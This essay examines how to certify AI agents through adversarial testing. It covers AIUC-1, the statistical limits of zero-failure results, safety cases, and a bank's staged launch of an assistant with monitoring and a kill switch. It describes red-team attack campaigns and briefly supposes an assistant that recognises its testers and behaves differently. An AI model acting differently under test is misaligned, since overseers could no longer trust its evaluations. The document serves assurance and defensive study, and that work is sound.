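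AIUC-1 comes closer to certifying behaviour. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched it in 2025 for AI agents, systems that can use tools and take actions. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, counts more than 50 controls in six areas, including security and data privacy. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation as an auditor, says an auditor must review the agent's production code, settings and logs. The agent must also face thousands of adversarial prompts before certification. The British standards company BSI also offers the certification, and its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes a similar combination of attack tests and audit. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* lists data leakage, the bank's concern, among the common risks for customer-service agents.

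"Thousands of prompts" means little unless we know what counts as one test. If an agent withstood 3,000 independent prompts, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.1% of prompts. If the same prompts came from 250 twelve-turn conversations, the bound would be 1.2% of conversations.

Zeltser's main concern is who controls the scheme. AIUC writes the framework, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Zack Korman, whom Zeltser cites, sees a conflict of interest at every step, and Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit-rating agencies paid by the companies they rate. AIUC's founders answer that failures of certified agents would cost their insurance business money. That gives AIUC an incentive to test well, but only for harm that leads to an insurance claim, and a customer whose salary date leaks to a neighbour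 may never make one.

The Cloud Security Alliance adds that AIUC's own team helps clients find and fix gaps during an assessment that typically takes four to eight weeks. This help probably makes agents safer. But if the final test reuses attacks the client has already patched against, the result will be weak evidence of how the agent handles other attacks.

The vendor also chooses which agent, tools and data flows to certify. AIUC retests agents every quarter, but Zeltser warns that the certificate reflects only the annual audit and advises buyers to ask for the latest retest.

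| Scheme | Who runs it | What the certificate states |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, outside assessment | Notified bodies | An identified system meets the Act's requirements, subject to any conditions |
| EU AI Act, internal control | The provider | There is no outside certificate. The provider declares that its system complies. |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Independent certification bodies | An organisation's AI management system meets the standard |
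| AIUC-1 | AIUC, with auditors it accredits | A particular agent met the framework's requirements |

### Failure rates that testing cannot show

Older industries have much stricter targets than the bank's 1%. Under US and European guidance for large airliners, a failure that would cause a catastrophe should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this at 95% confidence just by counting failures would take about three billion hours without one. That is about 340,000 years for one test system, or 340 years for a thousand running at once.

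Butler and Finelli (1993) set out this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and examined possible ways around it. One was to run several programs written by separate teams, so that the system would fail only if they all failed together. If three programs each failed once in 1,000 hours, and their failures were independent, all three would fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But experiments had shown that separately written programs fail on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. Testing whether their failures are independent at such low rates takes as long as testing the whole system. The bank would make the same mistake if it assumed that two filters that each miss 1% of attacks would together miss only one in 10,000.

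Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion from Bayesian statistics. Suppose someone begins with almost no idea of a system's failure rate and then sees it run for a time *t* without failing. Under a standard prior for that situation,

chance of no failure during a further period of k × *t* = 1/(1 + k)

The chance of getting through another period of the same length is therefore only one half, and the chance for a period ten times as long is one in 11. To be confident of a billion hours, an assessor must either watch for about that long or have been nearly convinced before the test began. Littlewood and Strigini argued only that testing can't establish such reliability, not that software can never achieve it.

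Aviation guidance deals with this by requiring stricter software development and checking as the consequences of failure get worse. It does not require a measured failure rate. The evidence comes from how engineers specified, wrote and reviewed the program, as well as from tests.

Testing can show that a system meets some industrial targets. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety equipment, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For equipment that acts only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown system, each level limits the chance that the equipment fails when needed.

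| Level | Chance of failure per demand | Independent demands without a failure needed to support the upper end, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 29,956 |

For equipment that works continuously, the limits are per hour, and SIL 4 requires less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Showing this by testing one unit would take about 34,000 years.

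The bank's bound of 1.5% per campaign is within the numerical range for SIL 1, the least demanding level, but this isn't enough to meet SIL 1, because the standard also requires particular development practices. In addition, a shutdown system responds to events such as overheating, whereas attackers look for the assistant's weak points.

Self-driving cars illustrate the problem with an everyday risk. RAND's *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses the rate for American drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years, during which the manufacturer would replace the software many times.

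### Combining tests with other evidence

If testing can't fully support the claim, other evidence has to help support it. An ordinary Bayesian calculation can combine the two, but it requires a complete prior, which few people could justify. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the other evidence supports, such as "we are 75% sure that the failure rate is at most 0.1%". The method then finds the least favourable result across all priors consistent with that statement. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues developed an early version in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011).

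Suppose the bank wants to be confident that the failure rate is at most 1%. Let θ be its confidence, before the test, that the rate is at most 0.1%. The least favourable prior puts all of θ at exactly 0.1% and all the remaining doubt just above 1%, where a bad assistant has the best chance of passing. If A is the chance of a clean test at 0.1% and B is the chance at 1%, then

confidence after a clean test ≥ θA / (θA + (1 − θ)B)

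The bank's 600 campaigns are statistically equivalent to about 250 independent ones, and its judge detects 80% of failures, so A is about 0.82 and B is about 0.13.

| Confidence before the test that the rate is at most 0.1% | Confidence after it that the rate is at most 1% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 67% |
| 50% | 86% |
| 76% | 95% |
| 90% | 98% |

The bank could therefore support its 1% claim at 95% confidence if it had good enough evidence from elsewhere, such as a review of the account system showing that most disclosures are impossible. However, "95% confidence" would not mean the same thing here as it does for the bound in the bank's report. The evidence also can't include the 600 campaigns, because the bank would then be counting them twice.

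A number like 76% is fairly open to question. Two engineers who read the same review might settle on 50% and 90%, which would leave the first with 14% doubt after the test and the second with 2%. The test doesn't show which engineer is right, but the method at least makes them state their disagreement openly.

Others find the method too pessimistic. It calculates as though an assistant's failure rate were either exactly 0.1% or just above 1%, which hardly anyone believes. In the extreme case, shown in the first row of the table, an assessor who won't commit to any prior confidence has none afterwards, however many clean campaigns the bank runs. An owner with a good product could fail just for having little paperwork.

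The method can also be too optimistic, because it makes conservative assumptions about the prior but not about the test. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2023) shows that assuming independent tests can make the conclusions extremely optimistic, and extends the method so that an assessor can include doubts about independence. The bank's figure of 250 effective campaigns is a rougher correction. Neither approach corrects for an attacker stronger than the one in the test.

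### The zero-failure result in a safety case

A safety case links each piece of evidence to a particular claim. The bank's overall claim might be that, during a limited launch, the assistant won't expose customers' accounts to more risk than the directors have accepted. That claim would depend on several narrower ones.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant can't fetch another customer's data | A review of the account system, and attempts to fetch such data through every tool | A tool that bypasses the ownership check |
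| Attackers rarely extract anything the assistant can still reach | The zero-failure result, with its bound, judge check and faulty copies | A stronger attacker, or an assistant that recognised the test |
| Production runs the version the bank tested | Version logs and regular harmless requests | An unannounced update by the supplier |
| Staff would notice a disclosure and stop the assistant | Drills with planted disclosures | A kind of disclosure that the monitoring doesn't recognise |

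The zero-failure result supports only the second row. A reviewer can test how much the case depends on this result by supposing that a better attacker succeeds in 20% of campaigns. The damage is small if the account system still blocks access to other customers' data, but the whole case fails if the assistant can look up any account.

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose certifying an agent as three separate layers. One checks the agent's plan against the user's wishes and the rules, another checks whether the agent may act under current conditions, and a third controls the action as it happens. They argue that no single filter can do all three jobs because the necessary information arrives at different times. If each layer does its job at least 99% of the time, all three do their jobs together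 at least 97% of the time, even if their failures are related.

That calculation applies when any one failure is enough to cause harm. If one layer backs up another, both could fail together as often as the more reliable one fails, so the bank can't multiply their failure rates, just as it couldn't with the two filters.

A long record without a disaster can also weaken a safety case by discouraging people from looking for hazards, and better arithmetic won't fix that. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who compiled the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and had treated the work as paperwork. Six hundred clean campaigns could make the bank's reviewers similarly complacent, so the bank should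 ask someone to argue against release and give that person time to find evidence.

### Whether testing can certify an assistant

Zero-failure testing works best for narrow products. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues designed their age-estimation test for vendors who want regulatory approval, and two of them work for Serve Legal, a company that checks age-restricted sales. The software receives a face and returns an age, so a certifier can collect faces from the people the software has to handle. The certifier can also make the test harder by adding faces, since a system that passes the larger set would also have passed the smaller one.

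They also report that in a simulation with 600 under-age faces, catching all of them meant that only 71% of adults passed without a manual check. With a different set of 1,500 faces, the figure was 77%. The larger set gave the better result only because the smaller one happened to contain a face with an unusually large error. A single odd case can therefore decide how useful a certified product is, so certifiers need to check the quality of their test material as carefully as its size.

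Supporters of narrow certification can also point to the older practice of certifying safes against human attackers. UL, a US testing organisation, rates safes by how long they withstand skilled testers with specified tools. A TL-30 rating means that the testers couldn't get in during 30 minutes of working time. Buyers understand that the rating covers a stated attacker and time limit, not every possible attack, and they can add alarms and guards. A certificate for an assistant could likewise state the attacker and attack budget used in testing, and it would tell buyers more about the assistant's behaviour than a certificate for its maker's management system.

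Sceptics answer that an assistant isn't enough like a safe. A supplier can replace a model overnight after certification, whereas the steel in a safe door doesn't change. A published jailbreak can work on every copy of an assistant within hours, but a burglar who learns a new technique still has to visit each safe. Unlike a safe, an assistant may also be able to recognise the testers and behave differently. Bensalem and colleagues add that nobody can list all the ways an agent might fail, and conclude that testing alone can't give the assurance that safety-critical uses need. They point to a benchmark on which none of 16 agents scored above 60% for safety, although they acknowledge that such results don't prove their argument. Their own proposal is also incomplete, as they have yet to work out how to estimate each layer's reliability from related runs or keep its guarantee valid as conditions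 change.

The sceptics are right to object to certificates that describe an assistant as safe, or that stay valid for years whatever the supplier changes. Their objections are weaker against a certificate that specifies the version, the attacker, the number of campaigns and the date, and that lapses when the assistant changes. Such a certificate would be useful for the bank's assistant, because a failure harms one customer at a time and the bank can limit what the assistant can reach. It would be a poor basis for releasing a system whose first failure could kill many people, because even a failure rate of one in 10,000 might be unacceptable and testing for lower rates soon becomes impractical.

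### The bank's release decision

No law requires the bank to get an outside certificate for this assistant, so its directors have to decide. They turn down release 4.2 because it missed its target and because it can look up any customer's account, which means nothing outside the model would have stopped it from disclosing the neighbour's salary date.

The engineers make the account system enforce the rule. In release 4.3, the assistant can fetch only the logged-in customer's accounts, regardless of what anyone writes in the conversation. It can prepare a change to an account, but the customer must approve it on a separate screen. The assistant still has one route to other people's data, because it has to check whether a payment recipient's name matches the account number.

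Release 4.3 is a new target, so the bank tests it from the beginning. This time it runs 15 campaigns on each of 60 new scenarios, several of which attack the name check. If all 900 campaigns end without a severe failure, the bound is just under 1%, assuming the same correlation and judge sensitivity as before.

The directors approve a launch to 5,000 of the bank's 500,000 customers. If attackers run 20 campaigns a month against a group of that size and 1% succeed, the bank would expect one disclosure every five months, compared with 20 a month with a full launch. Attackers with better methods could do more damage, but the small launch limits that too.

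The bank also limits repeated attempts. If the assistant refuses a customer's requests about other people's accounts three times in a day, it passes the customer to a member of staff. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 3% for three attempts and 26% for thirty.

Monitoring has to find failures that nobody reports, since a customer whose details leak may never know. A program checks that every account lookup is for the logged-in customer and stops the assistant if one isn't. Staff read every chat in which the assistant refused a request about someone else, plus a random sample of the rest. Each month, a colleague plants a few disclosures from invented accounts to see how many the monitoring catches. Staff can switch the assistant off and send customers to the telephone line, and they practise doing so before launch.

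A month without a detected failure isn't a good reason to open the assistant to everybody. From that record alone, Littlewood and Strigini's calculation would give the bank a one-in-11 chance of a clean second month with ten times as many customers, and a one-in-three chance with twice as many. The bank also has its test results, so its real chances are probably better, but it still decides to double the number of customers at each stage rather than multiply it by ten.

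The directors also agree in advance which events will lead to more testing.

| Event | What the bank does |
|---|---|
| The supplier changes the model, its filters or its default settings | Stays on the old version if it can, and tests the new one in full before using it |
| The bank adds a tool, a language or a new source of text | Writes scenarios for the addition, then runs a full test |
| Staff confirm a severe failure | Switches off the affected function, repairs it and runs a full test on new scenarios |
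| Someone publishes a technique that works on similar assistants | Tries it within a day, and pauses the expansion if it works |
| The assistant completes fewer than 95% of the harmless requests | Pauses the expansion until staff find out what changed |
| A year passes without a full test | Runs one with the strongest attacker then available |

A full test of 900 campaigns takes up to 84 hours of conversation if the bank runs them one after another, plus 75 hours of reading. The bank has time for that once a month but not after every small edit to the assistant's instructions, so it collects routine changes into a monthly release. For an urgent security fix, it runs a short test first, keeps the number of customers the same, and completes the full test before adding more.
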